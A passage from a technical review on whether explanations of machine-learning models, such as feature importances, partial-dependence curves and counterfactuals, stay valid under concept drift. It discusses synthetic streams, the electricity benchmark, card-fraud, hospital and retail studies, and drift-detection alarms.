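The exact importances above are correct for the rule but may not be for the forest. A score of zero for commission, for example, would be wrong for the forest. In the iSAGE trials on a similar stream, commission received a clear share of the importance when hidden features were filled in without regard to the other features. It received almost none when they were filled in conditionally on the other features, because salary already reveals whether there is a commission.

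In another trial, Muschalik and colleagues joined several streams, each with its own rule and its own fixed, pre-trained model. They calculated each model's SAGE values in advance so that they could measure how far the running scores were from the true values, and repeated the trial 20 times. When drifts were frequent, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.283 for a sliding window of 500 observations, despite the window using 20 times as many model evaluations. When drifts were rare, the errors were 0.015 and 0.049. However, the window sometimes reached the new values sooner than iSAGE.

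This is the cleanest test of an incremental method among these trials, but the model switches at the same moment as the rule. An online model would need time to learn the new rule, adding a delay that this test leaves out.

### The reversed hyperplane

Muschalik and colleagues designed a hyperplane stream to show what an importance score can hide. It has two normally distributed features and some noise:

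$$Z = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon$$

An observation is in class 1 if $1/(1+e^{-Z})$ is at least 0.1, that is, if $Z$ is at least about −2.2. For the first 20,000 observations, $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta_2$ is −0.5. Then the two coefficients swap values, so the effect of $X_1$ changes from positive to negative. The experiment trained a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree on the stream and used iPDP and iPFI to explain the tree.

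The PD curve for $X_1$ changed from rising to falling. The importance scores also changed, so they could have set off an alarm, but they didn't show that the direction had reversed. In a calculation for a perfect model without noise, shuffling $X_1$ raises the error rate by about 0.36 before the drift and 0.25 after it, while shuffling $X_2$ raises it by about 0.25 before and 0.36 after. $X_1$ would seem to have become somewhat less important, and its score would be positive throughout.

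The demonstration works, but it isn't a pure test of real drift. Muschalik and colleagues also swapped the features' means and variances, so $X_1$ moved from around 100 to around 200, $X_2$ moved the other way, and the old and new data don't overlap. In the new region the old formula gives a $Z$ of about 150, which puts practically everyone in class 1, and the new formula does the same in the old region. A single rule that assigns class 1 only when both formulas do would therefore produce practically the same labels before and after the drift. The stream could just as well be an example of virtual drift, where the rule stays fixed and the data move into a region the model has never seen.

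The old curve covers values of $X_1$ near 100, which no longer occur, so a reader who checked the range would know not to use it. If the effect had reversed over the same range of values, checking the range would not show that the curve was out of date. Exchanging only the coefficients, with both features centred on zero, would have tested that case.

The change of range also slows iPDP. In this trial, its grid runs from the lowest to the highest value among the last 2,000 observations, so for 2,000 observations after the drift it covers both regions and the empty space between them. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the weight of the old range in the lowest grid point then takes about 3,000 more observations to fall to 5%.

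Muschalik and colleagues separated the two kinds of drift in an Agrawal stream with three phases. At first, the rule uses age and education, and the curve for salary is flat. Then a new rule uses age and salary, and the curve is no longer flat. Later, salaries move to a new range while the rule stays the same. In all three phases, the iPDP curves for a forest of ten trees showed the same effects as ordinary PD curves.

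### Counterfactual explanations that expire

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of one input, as close to the original as possible, that the model puts in a different class. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Applicant B earns 25,000, owes 10,000 and has a risk of 25% under the original formula, 5 + 50 × debt / income. The lender can tell B that a debt of 7,500 would have been low enough, because it would have given a risk of 20%. If the lender later updates the model and the 50 becomes 80, a debt of 7,500 gives a risk of 29%, and B would have to reduce the debt to about 4,700.

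A stale counterfactual is easier to check than a stale curve because it is valid if the current model puts it in the desired class and invalid otherwise. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (May 2026), Kostrzewa and colleagues measured how quickly validity declines on the rotating hyperplane, Sine and SEA streams, each with gradual drift. They used 1,000 initial observations to train an online logistic regression and an adaptive Hoeffding tree and to generate the counterfactuals, then updated the models on a stream of another 2,000 observations. They repeated the experiment five times.

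The counterfactuals came from RobX, which looks for ones likely to stay valid when the model changes. The table gives averages at the end of the stream. Distance is how far a counterfactual is from the original input, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. The last column is for counterfactuals generated for the final model by Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the original input.

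| Stream | Model | Validity if unchanged | Validity if repaired | Distance if unchanged | Distance if repaired | Distance if newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Hyperplane | Hoeffding tree | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Sine | Logistic regression | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Sine | Hoeffding tree | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
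| SEA | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| SEA | Hoeffding tree | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

On the hyperplane stream, about two thirds of the unchanged counterfactuals were no longer valid. The tree's mean validity of 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs, so at least one run must have kept well over half of its counterfactuals valid. The mean of 0.29 for logistic regression is much more dependable, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

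Hardly any counterfactuals became invalid on SEA, but this depended on how RobX had placed them. When Kostrzewa and colleagues started from Growing Spheres instead, validity fell on SEA too. Those counterfactuals lie only a little beyond the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to invalidate them. In the standard SEA generator, the threshold varies between 7 and 9.5 and the features run from 0 to 10, so the boundary moves by at most 0.18 in scaled units. A counterfactual well beyond the boundary can stay valid after such a shift. A boundary that keeps turning, as in the hyperplane stream, can move much further at some points.

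### Repairing a counterfactual

Kostrzewa and colleagues propose to repair counterfactuals instead of generating new ones. After every ten observations, their method compares each stored counterfactual with the current model. If the model now puts the original input itself in the desired class, the method drops the counterfactual, because the person no longer needs it. If the counterfactual has left the desired class, or the model's probability for that class has fallen below 0.6, the method moves it a small step:

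$$x' \leftarrow x' + 0.05\,\frac{2\hat{u} + \hat{r}}{\lVert 2\hat{u} + \hat{r} \rVert}$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual, $\hat{r}$ is the direction back to the original input, and $\hat{u}$ is a correction. In the version shown in the table, the correction points towards nearby recent observations that have the desired label and that the model classifies correctly. A second version makes small random changes to the counterfactual, computes the model's probability for each, and fits a linear model to these probabilities to find the direction in which the probability rises fastest. It works even for trees, which have no gradient, but it did slightly worse with them, with a final validity of 0.97 on the hyperplane and 0.95 on Sine.

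The correction gets twice the weight of the pull towards the original because the two often conflict. If they had equal weight and pointed in exactly opposite directions, they would cancel and the counterfactual would not move. With equal weights, average validity was 0.85 for the first version and 0.79 for the second, compared with 0.99 or more for both when the correction had double weight.

Repair restored nearly all the lost validity, but a repaired counterfactual requires about twice as much change as a new one from Growing Spheres. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute the extra change to keeping counterfactuals plausible. Most of it seems to have been present before repair, since the unchanged counterfactuals in the table were already at distances of 0.49 to 0.67 and repair added at most 0.07.

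Whether repair is better than starting again depends on how the lender weighs speed, validity and plausibility. The quickest alternative is to take the nearest stored observation that the model puts in the desired class. On the hyperplane with the tree, this took 0.05 seconds for eight rounds, against 2.4 seconds for 200 rounds of repair, and every counterfactual it produced was valid. Repaired counterfactuals were more plausible. With logistic regression on the hyperplane, 92% of the recent observations around them had the desired label, compared with 51% for the nearest-observation method. New counterfactuals from RobX were better still in that setting, at 100% and a distance of 0.50, but running RobX once with the tree took 8.4 seconds.

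### Advice that fails although the model stays the same

Repairing a counterfactual also changes the advice. Applicant B may spend a year paying off debt to reach 7,500 and then learn that the target is now 4,700. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that recomputing the advice doesn't solve this, because the new advice also takes time to follow.

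De Toni and colleagues show that advice can fail when people's features follow a trend, even if the model and $P(Y \mid X)$ stay fixed. Suppose B gets the debt down to 7,500, but meanwhile wages fall and B's income drops from 25,000 to 22,500. The unchanged model now gives a risk of 21.7%, and the lender rejects B again. Asking for a bit more than necessary does not always prevent this, because De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed safety margin there is some trend and some waiting time that make it too small.

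For a linear classifier, the prediction for an applicant who received an explanation can change by at most the sum of two terms, one for the change in the model's coefficients and one for the change in the applicant's features. This resembles the split into a model term and a data term for PD curves, but the data term here concerns only that applicant, so it can be large even when the applicants as a group look the same as before.

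In the synthetic trials, they simulated 10,000 people over 100 time steps, trained a neural network on the first step, computed advice for 250 people it had rejected, and applied that advice at later steps. By step 50, the advice failed more often when the trend was stronger, even with a safety margin. Their own method, which bases advice on what each person's features will probably be when the advice takes effect, failed less often. But in these trials they gave the method the stream's true causal equations, which no lender has.

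### Counterfactuals for groups

Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, use counterfactuals to describe drift. They divide the observations into groups and find one change for each group, such as a certain reduction in debt, that moves as many members as possible into the other class. After a drift, they retrain the model, find the groups again, match each new group to the nearest old one, and compare the changes. They also look at each feature's average in each class and how much the old and new models disagree.

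The three examples are small synthetic data sets in which each class consists of separate clusters. In one, two clusters exchange labels but no observations move. The models disagree on half the data, and the changes the groups need reverse direction. In another, some clusters move, along with part of the boundary. The overall disagreement is only 0.1, but it is 0.32 around one group, and the change that group needs also shifts direction. Class averages alone could not distinguish moving clusters from clusters that exchange labels.

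The remaining example is harder to interpret. One cluster of class 1 disappears, and the retrained model makes practically the same predictions as the old one, yet the changes for the remaining groups differ moderately. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's logic has shifted, but the change in the data may be a better explanation. Their method looks for plausible counterfactuals in regions with many observations, so when a cluster disappears, groups that used to move towards it have to move elsewhere, even if the model is frozen. Recomputing the group changes for the old model on the new data, as for the data term of a PD curve, would show whether the data explain the difference.

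### How often explanations fail outside these streams

A single well-designed stream is enough to prove that an old explanation can fail, and the trials above prove it for importance scores, PD curves and counterfactuals. They can't show how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters chose the drift. The six validity figures for unchanged counterfactuals average 0.68, but this has no meaning beyond the experiment, because a faster hyperplane would have lowered the average and another stream like SEA would have raised it. Kostrzewa and colleagues call their work a proof of concept for simple streams with controlled, gradual drift.

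The generators also leave out some ways explanations can go wrong. If features are independent, PD and ALE curves have the same shape, and a change in correlation alone can't occur. *CaDrift* (2026) criticizes most existing generators for using simple functions and drawing each observation independently of earlier ones. It proposes a generator in which features cause one another and earlier values affect later ones.

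Most of the trials also change the rule for everyone. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Agrawal generator so that the drift affects only one randomly chosen subgroup, and finds that common drift detectors may miss it if the subgroup is small. A PD curve has the same weakness because it is an average. If the effect of a feature changes by 40 points for 5% of applicants and stays the same for the rest, the curve moves by only 2 points, and someone in that 5% would learn almost nothing from the new plot about how the feature now affects them.

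The iPFI trials date from 2022 and the iPDP and iSAGE trials from 2023. They mainly test whether a running estimate keeps up with the model. The later work on counterfactuals adds a direct count of the explanations that stop working. Test streams have also become more realistic. Pfahringer (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, criticizes oversimplified generators and inserts drifts into seven real data sets, for example by swapping labels or permuting features. The framework is meant for comparing drift detectors, but its streams could also test explanations. Their features have realistic correlations, although the experimenter still decides what changes and when.

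## Experiments on recorded real-world data

Researchers can also test explanations on records collected for another purpose, replaying them in time order as if each one had just arrived. A lender could do this with ten years of finished loans. The correlations between features and the changes over time are real, but usually nobody knows whether or when the relation between features and labels changed.

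*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reviews more than 150 papers and finds that the field relied on about 15 real data sets. Researchers often take falling accuracy as a sign of drift, although noise or overfitting can also lower accuracy. Some of the data sets can't contain drift. One lists about a million poker hands in no particular order, so any two stretches of it have the same distribution.

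Many researchers therefore add drift to real data, and the review warns that this can bias a study towards the result its authors wanted.

The amount of drift also depends on which periods a researcher compares. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) measures the distance between distributions in several real data sets. In a record of airline flights, the distribution of the features changes a lot from Friday to Saturday but hardly at all from the first week to the second. A feature effect averaged over Friday's flights might look out of date on Saturday, while one averaged over a whole week would still be current.

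Occasionally the researcher knows what changed. The same paper compares satellite images of French land from May and November 2013, labeled by how people used each plot that year. The labels are the same in both months, but farmers harvested many of the crops in between, so the reflected light differs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the two months is 0.68 for $P(X)$ and 0.48 for $P(Y \mid X)$. A vegetation index and a water index each drifted relatively little on their own but a lot in combination with most other features. Checks on single features would understate that change, although some of the difference may be error in the estimated distances, which grows with the number of features.

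### The electricity stream

The best-known recorded stream comes from the electricity market of New South Wales in Australia. It has 45,312 half-hourly records from May 1996 to December 1998. The label is whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The features include price and demand in New South Wales and neighbouring Victoria, and the power transferred between the two states. According to *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), this stream is one of two real data sets for which researchers have identified when a drift occurred.

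Muschalik and colleagues trained an adaptive random forest of ten trees on this stream and used iPDP to follow the effect of *vicprice*, the price in Victoria. They plotted the iPDP curve when ADWIN detected a change in a score computed from that curve, including after 22,293, 35,893 and 43,957 observations. They report that the feature had no effect for about the first 22,000 observations because its value was always zero. The effect then became U-shaped and later, over a wider range of prices, closer to a straight line.

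An analyst who kept the flat curve would have been badly wrong about the later forest. The trial shows that a stale effect curve can mislead on real data as well as on synthetic streams. It is weaker evidence about the electricity market. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020) explains that *vicprice* and two other features joined the data set when a national market opened on 2 May 1997, and that the older rows are filled with constant values. A decision tree can't split on a constant, so the early curve would have been flat even if Victoria's price had been an excellent predictor all along.

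The timing is also odd, because at 48 records a day, 2 May 1997 falls at about record 17,300, some 5,000 records before the point given in the iPDP paper. (The paper's appendix puts the change at about record 20,000.) iPDP's smoothing can't explain a delay of 5,000 records, because with $\alpha$ at 0.001 the curves from before the change would have less than 1% of the weight by then. Perhaps the forest was slow to start using the new feature.

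*Understanding Concept Drift* attributes most of the change in May 1997 to $P(X)$, mainly to the three added features. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* finds that only two of these features matter for explaining the change and that the third, *vicprice*, barely moved. Both can be right if Victoria's price began to vary by small amounts around its old constant. Its distribution would then be completely different, but its average would hardly have changed.

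The later change, from a U shape to something closer to a line, has at least three possible causes. The relation between the prices and the label may have changed, the later records may have included prices absent from the earlier ones, or the forest may have learned more from additional data. Running a saved copy of the earlier forest on the later records would have separated the model term from the data term, but the trial compares only the forest's successive curves.

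### Swapped columns on the same stream

An experiment with iPFI, the running permutation importance, added a drift to the electricity data. After 20,000 records, the values of the most important feature were exchanged with those of a randomly chosen one, while a forest of 50 trees continued to learn. The experiment compared iPFI's scores with permutation scores recomputed at fixed intervals. The error is the sum of the differences over all features, after scaling the scores to between 0 and 1.

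| How iPFI picks replacement values | Median error before the swap | Median error after the swap | Median error after a gradual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole past | 0.041 | 0.353 | 0.321 |
| Mostly from recent records | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

With uniform sampling, the forest adapted but its explanation stayed wrong, because even at the end of the stream 44% of the replacement values came from before the swap.

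The result about sampling is clear, but suddenly swapping two columns is more like a data-file error than a change in an electricity market. The swap also came only about 2,700 records after the natural drift of May 1997. Most of the records before the swap predate that drift, so the median errors in the first column don't show how well either sampling method handled the drift.

### Criticisms of the electricity benchmark

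In the Electricity benchmark, long runs of rising prices alternate with long runs of falling prices. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, therefore tested a rule that ignores every feature and repeats the last label. The rule was right 85.3% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if the labels were independent. Only two of the eleven learning algorithms she tested did better. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree did worse, at 83.6%.

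She also considered a classifier that restarts at random and predicts the most common label since its last restart. Without restarts, it always predicts a fall and is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as restarts become more frequent, up to the same 85.3%. The restarts are unrelated to drift, so high accuracy on this stream doesn't show that a method detects or adapts to drift well.

Researchers still use the electricity price data. In *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025), a new model's error rate settles at about 14.6%, and the paper suggests that the lack of sudden jumps may reflect the model's ability to adapt. Using the previous label as the prediction gives an error rate of 14.7%. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) calls the data set "entirely disconnected from practical challenges". It notes that the original report never mentions streams or identifies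 any specific drift, and recommends treating electricity prices as an ordinary forecasting problem.

The runs of labels make effect curves harder to interpret. An online forest can do well on this stream by following the latest run, so its predictions may change whenever prices switch from rising to falling. The curve for *vicprice* could then change shape even if the relation between the two states' prices had not. iPDP would still describe the forest correctly, but a reader could easily mistake the effect of the forest's reliance on recent labels for a change in the market.

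### Card payments

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) asks more directly whether old explanations remain accurate. He took 590,540 card transactions from a public fraud-detection competition in time order, used the first 60% for training, and divided the rest into four equal windows.

The model is an isolation forest, which detects unusual transactions without using the fraud labels. Each tree splits the data at random, and a transaction that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score. The explanations come from ExIFFI, which follows a transaction down each tree. At every split, it credits the feature used there with the number of training transactions above the split divided by the number on the transaction's side below it. A split that takes a transaction from a group of 100 to a group of 5 gives its feature a credit of 20, while one that leaves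 it in a group of 95 gives about 1.05.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's top five features with their medians from the training period, which gives an altered transaction $x'$, and computed the relative change in the anomaly score $s$:

$$\frac{|s(x') - s(x)|}{|s(x)|}$$

Replacing the features picked out by the explanation should change the score a lot if those features matter. For the frozen forest, the relative change averaged 0.0349 in the first window, so a score of 0.600 would move by about 0.021. This change is small because the forest's decisions depend on most of the 376 features, but it is many times larger than the change from replacing five random features.

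### Was it only virtual drift?

Ozechi wanted to study virtual drift alone, so he tested for both virtual and real drift. To detect changes in $P(X)$, he compared each feature's distribution in each window with its distribution in the training period. Between 54% and 70% of the features differed significantly, depending on the window.

He tested for changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ in two ways. First, he trained a random forest to predict fraud on data from the training period and applied it to each window. Its ability to rank fraudulent transactions above legitimate ones didn't fall significantly in any window. Second, he trained a classifier to tell training transactions from later ones, with and without the fraud label as an input alongside the features. If the relation between features and fraud had changed, adding the label should have raised accuracy. Accuracy was 68% to 70% with or without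 it, and the adjusted p-value was 0.81 in every window.

Neither test has much power when fraud is this rare. Suppose the risk of fraud doubles for every kind of transaction, and the classifier uses the features to give a transaction a 70% probability of being old. Learning that it was fraudulent doubles the odds that it is new, from 3:7 to 6:7. The best guess is still "old", so the label doesn't improve accuracy here, even though $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed everywhere. The label can help when the features are less informative. But if the risk rises from 3.5% to 7%, the label adds at most 1.75 percentage points of accuracy with equal numbers of old and new transactions. The random forest test can also miss this change, because doubling every risk doesn't change their ranking.

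The fraud rate in the study fell from 4.32% in the first window to 3.13% in the third, then rose to 3.75% in the fourth. Either virtual or real drift could cause changes of this size. Ozechi's results are compatible with purely virtual drift but don't establish it.

### The 9.1% fall in fidelity

The fidelity of the frozen forest's explanations fell by 9.1% between the first and last windows, which Ozechi describes as his central empirical finding. He also trained a separate forest on each of the four windows, and tested these and the frozen forest on every window.

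| Forest trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% (frozen) | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

Each explanation covers a forest's own scores for the transactions in that window, so these numbers don't measure the fidelity of outdated explanations. Fidelity seems to decline because the later transactions are harder to explain with five features, whichever forest scores them, rather than because the forests are out of date. All five forests have their highest fidelity in window 1, including the one that Ozechi trained on window 4, which has its lowest fidelity in window 4.

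The loss of fidelity may simply reflect importance spreading across more features. For the frozen forest, the top five features' share of importance fell from 0.18 to 0.17, and the effective number of features rose from 206 to 222. When a score depends on more features, replacing five of them changes it less, even if they are the five most important. An explanation that named more features might not have lost any fidelity.

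### Old explanations for a new forest

Another experiment tests staleness more directly. For each window, Ozechi trained a new forest on all the data up to and including that window. He then replaced the top five features of either the new forest or the old one, and measured how much the new forest's score changed. Replacing the old forest's top features produced 75%, 72%, 77% and 72% of the change produced by replacing the new forest's own.

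The old explanations were still useful, since the features they identified produced about 14 to 16 times as much change as random features. The gap also didn't widen over the four windows, and Ozechi concludes that the loss from using an old explanation stays constant as drift accumulates.

But that gap may have little to do with drift. An isolation forest splits at random, so two forests trained on the same data would also differ in which five of the 376 features matter most. Each forest's own five would then have an advantage when scored by that forest. One would expect a gap of roughly the same size in every window if most of it came from this randomness. Training a second forest on the original data and measuring the gap between it and the first would have shown how much of the reported gap drift could explain.

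The new forests also share most of their training data with the old one, from 86% for window 1 down to 60% for window 4. But each retrained forest in the fidelity table was trained on a single window, so the two sets of results describe different ways of retraining. The 72% to 77% might have been lower for a lender that discards its old data at each update.

Fidelity and detection performance declined together in Ozechi's data, although he argues that fidelity needs its own monitoring because measures of detection don't reveal its loss. The frozen forest's F1 score, which combines how many frauds it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, so someone watching that score would have known that something was wrong.

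He acknowledges that the study covers one data set, one kind of detector and one explanation method. A supervised classifier could behave differently because it learns from the labels. After real drift, retraining it can reverse a feature's effect, whereas an isolation forest can't respond to a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

### Emergency departments

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied drift caused by COVID-19 rather than added artificially. Their data covered 82,402 visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. They trained boosted trees on the first 40,309 visits to predict, from information available at triage, whether the hospital would admit a patient. They then froze the model and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the national lockdown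 of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 visits after it.

The model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen discharged one, fell from 0.856 to 0.826. The fall was statistically significant but small, although the patients had changed dramatically. Fewer walked in, far fewer came with wounds, and the hospital admitted a much larger share.

Duckworth and colleagues also computed SHAP values for every visit, converted them into shares that add up to one, and averaged the shares by week. During the pandemic, respiration rate, mode of arrival and the triage discriminator (a more specific description of the complaint) became more important, while the recorded complaint and the number of other illnesses became less so.

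Because the model was frozen, all of these changes came from the data. Some came from how staff kept records. The hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in the triage discriminator. They also recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients. A ranking of features from the previous summer would have been out of date by April, even though the model still gave the same prediction for the same inputs.

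Converting contributions to shares makes individual features harder to interpret. If respiration rate contributes 1 point and the other features contribute 9, its share is 10%. If the others fall to 4 points because the complaint has become less informative, its share doubles, although the model's response to breathing hasn't changed. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that the share could give early warning of respiratory disease, since it also peaked in December 2019, possibly with the flu season, but one winter of data is weak evidence for that. They acknowledge that they can't formally detect real drift, so they can't say whether the relation between symptoms and admission changed.

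A later hospital study covers a much longer period but provides less information about explanations. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested a frozen model and two retrained versions on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

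| Model | AUROC | Average error in daily bed forecast | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.875 | 7.4 beds | 4.7 |
| Retrained every quarter | 0.892 | 4.5 beds | 2.8 |
| Retrained every half-year | 0.893 | 4.0 beds | 2.6 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates. The frozen model's error had been 1.2 points on the original data. The model still ranked patients as well as before, with an average AUROC slightly above the original 0.860. But its predicted admission rates had drifted away from the actual rates, so its PD curves would have become a poorer guide to how often the hospital admitted patients.

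Williams and colleagues computed SHAP values but pooled them over all six years and every version of the quarterly retrained model. Recent hospital admissions ranked as the most useful feature, followed by triage category and presenting complaint. The pooled plot can't show whether any of these effects changed, although the distribution of presenting complaints differed strongly from the training data in all but one quarter. The researchers could have separated the model term from the data term, since they had the frozen model, its successors and each quarter's patients.

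### Supply-chain forecasts

In *DriftGuard*, Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026) used SHAP values to diagnose drift in retail sales forecasts. They took daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and altered a random 20% of the series from day 1,800 onwards. Their scenarios included a 20% cut in sales to imitate a recession, a weaker holiday season and fluctuations three times as large.

The system detected 97.8% of the drifts, after 4.2 days on average. The forecast error rose from 4.8% to 19.2% of sales after the drift and fell to 5.7% once the system had retrained the worst-affected models. To find the cause, the system subtracts each feature's average SHAP value before the drift from its average afterwards, and treats features with a large increase as drivers of the error.

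That last step is doubtful because SHAP values divide up a forecast, not its error. Suppose a model predicts that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. If a recession cuts sales from 100 to 80, the SHAP value of today's sales falls from 0 to −20, measured from the old average of 100. Today's sales then stand out in the comparison, even though they are the reason the model adjusts correctly, and the recession isn't among the features. Alam and colleagues knew the true cause in every scenario because they had created it, but they report no test of how often the diagnosis was right.

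The added drift is also simpler than real drift. When Alam and colleagues imitate a new competitor, sales decline but the store's prices and promotions stay the same, whereas a real retailer would probably respond. The reported return of up to 417 times the computing cost was calculated with a formula that converts forecast errors into inventory costs, rather than measured from a retailer's actual savings.

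### Replayed records and live systems

All of these studies replay records, and none examined explanations in a system that people were using at the time. The study by Williams and colleagues is the closest to a live study in design. They registered it as a clinical trial before developing the model and call it a prospective "in silico" trial, but they used visits already in the hospital's files and say that real-world validation is still necessary. Duckworth and colleagues describe their evaluation as retrospective.

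Replaying recorded data can show that an explanation no longer fits the current model or data, but not whether it misled anyone. No doctor in Southampton relied on the old importance ranking, and no fraud analyst investigated the wrong features because of an old explanation, so the studies can't show how much harm a 25% loss of fidelity does.

Replays can also supply labels sooner than a deployed model would receive them. In the electricity trials, the forest could learn from each label immediately after predicting it. If a lender replayed its loans this way, its model would receive the outcome of a five-year loan on the day of the application, and both the model and its importance scores would seem to adapt to drift years faster than they could in practice. A stricter replay would withhold each label until the date the lender learned it.

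Finally, recorded data don't show how people would react to a model that wasn't in use at the time. If a lender tells rejected applicants that their debt was too high, some will pay it down and apply again, which changes the reference data for the next explanation. Fraudsters who notice which payments a new detector blocks may change how they pay, but Ozechi's transaction data contain no such reactions to his isolation forest.

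## Which signals show that an explanation needs recomputing

Anyone who runs a model on a changing stream has to decide when to recompute its explanations, usually without knowing whether anything has changed. They can recompute them after every update, on a schedule, or when an alarm goes off.

Recomputing explanations after every model update keeps them current but takes computing time. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, warn that too many updated explanations can overwhelm a user. Noisy data can also change a model in ways that soon reverse, so some of the new explanations would be uninformative.

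A schedule limits how old an explanation can get but doesn't respond to drift between updates. If the lender redraws its curves every quarter, which is every 3,600 applicants, an abrupt drift leaves them out of date for 1,800 applicants on average. An alarm might detect the drift after 100 applicants, but if it misses the drift, the old curves stay in use indefinitely. The lender can use both. If the alarm catches nine drifts in ten and the quarterly update corrects the curves after the rest, the average delay falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,800 = 270 applicants.

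Computing time hardly matters for effect curves on a slow stream. Redrawing the lender's eight curves once a month takes only 67 model evaluations per new applicant. Alarms save more computation on a fast sensor stream, or when the lender keeps a separate explanation for each of many customers. Replacing the model with a retrained one always requires new explanations, so between replacements an alarm only has to detect changes in the data.

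### Alarms on the model's errors

Most drift detectors, including DDM and usually ADWIN, monitor a model's errors and therefore need labels. Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 such methods, 11 of them single detectors, on two recorded streams and six synthetic ones, each with 40,000 observations and three drifts. After an alarm, the program retrained a Hoeffding tree or a naive Bayes model on recent observations. The detector's score was that classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

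With Hoeffding trees, the single detectors averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 on the synthetic streams with abrupt drift and between 0.58 and 0.60 on those with gradual drift. The adaptive random forest scored 0.94 on both.

The scores are not enough to conclude that all single detectors work about equally well, because they don't measure how many drifts each one found, how late it found them, or how many of its alarms were false. On the two Sine streams, all but one of the 22 results with Hoeffding trees lay between 0.49 and 0.56, although the forest scored at least 0.97. Khan and Sadaoui set the window of recent observations to 50, so the retrained trees may have had too little data, whichever detector triggered the retraining.

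An error rate can also rise because one class has become more common. Suppose the lender's classifier predicts default for every high-debt applicant. With the January figures in the earlier table of drift types, it catches a third of the defaulters, clears six sevenths of the repayers, and misclassifies 20.8% of all applicants. In the table's last row, defaults rise but the profiles of defaulters and repayers stay the same. The classifier still catches a third and clears six sevenths, but it misclassifies 30% of applicants. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore monitors recall (here, the share of defaulters caught) and specificity (the share of repayers cleared). In trials on synthetic streams and four real data sets, this detector raised no extra alarms when only the class frequencies changed, while detectors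 based on the error rate did.

But an alarm in that case can be useful for explanations. In the last row, the default rate rises from 10% to 25% for low-debt applicants and from 25% to 50% for high-debt ones. A model that learns the new rates shows a 25-point gap between the groups instead of a 15-point one, so its old debt curve is out of date even if recall and specificity haven't changed.

The lender also learns outcomes late, and only for the loans it grants. Until a label arrives, Prati and de Faria count the case using the model's predicted class probabilities. The estimate's bias depends on how closely those probabilities match actual frequencies. Real drift makes a frozen model's probabilities wrong, so the estimate is least reliable when the lender most needs a drift alarm. In their trials, counting cases this way recovered recall in some real settings but only partly succeeded for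 specificity and precision.

### Models that recover before the alarm

Online models are harder to monitor this way because they correct their own errors. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, paired an adaptive random forest of ten trees with a separate monitor that read the forest's errors. The monitor was a CUSUM detector, which adds up errors in excess of the normal rate:

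$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, $p_0$ is the error rate before the drift, and $\delta$ is a small allowance, 0.01 in this trial. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold.

If a drift permanently raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, $S_t$ would grow by 0.32 per observation on average and reach a threshold of 50 after about 156 observations. But the forest relearns before then, so the extra errors stop and $S_t$ falls. With that threshold, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of the drifts, whatever their size.

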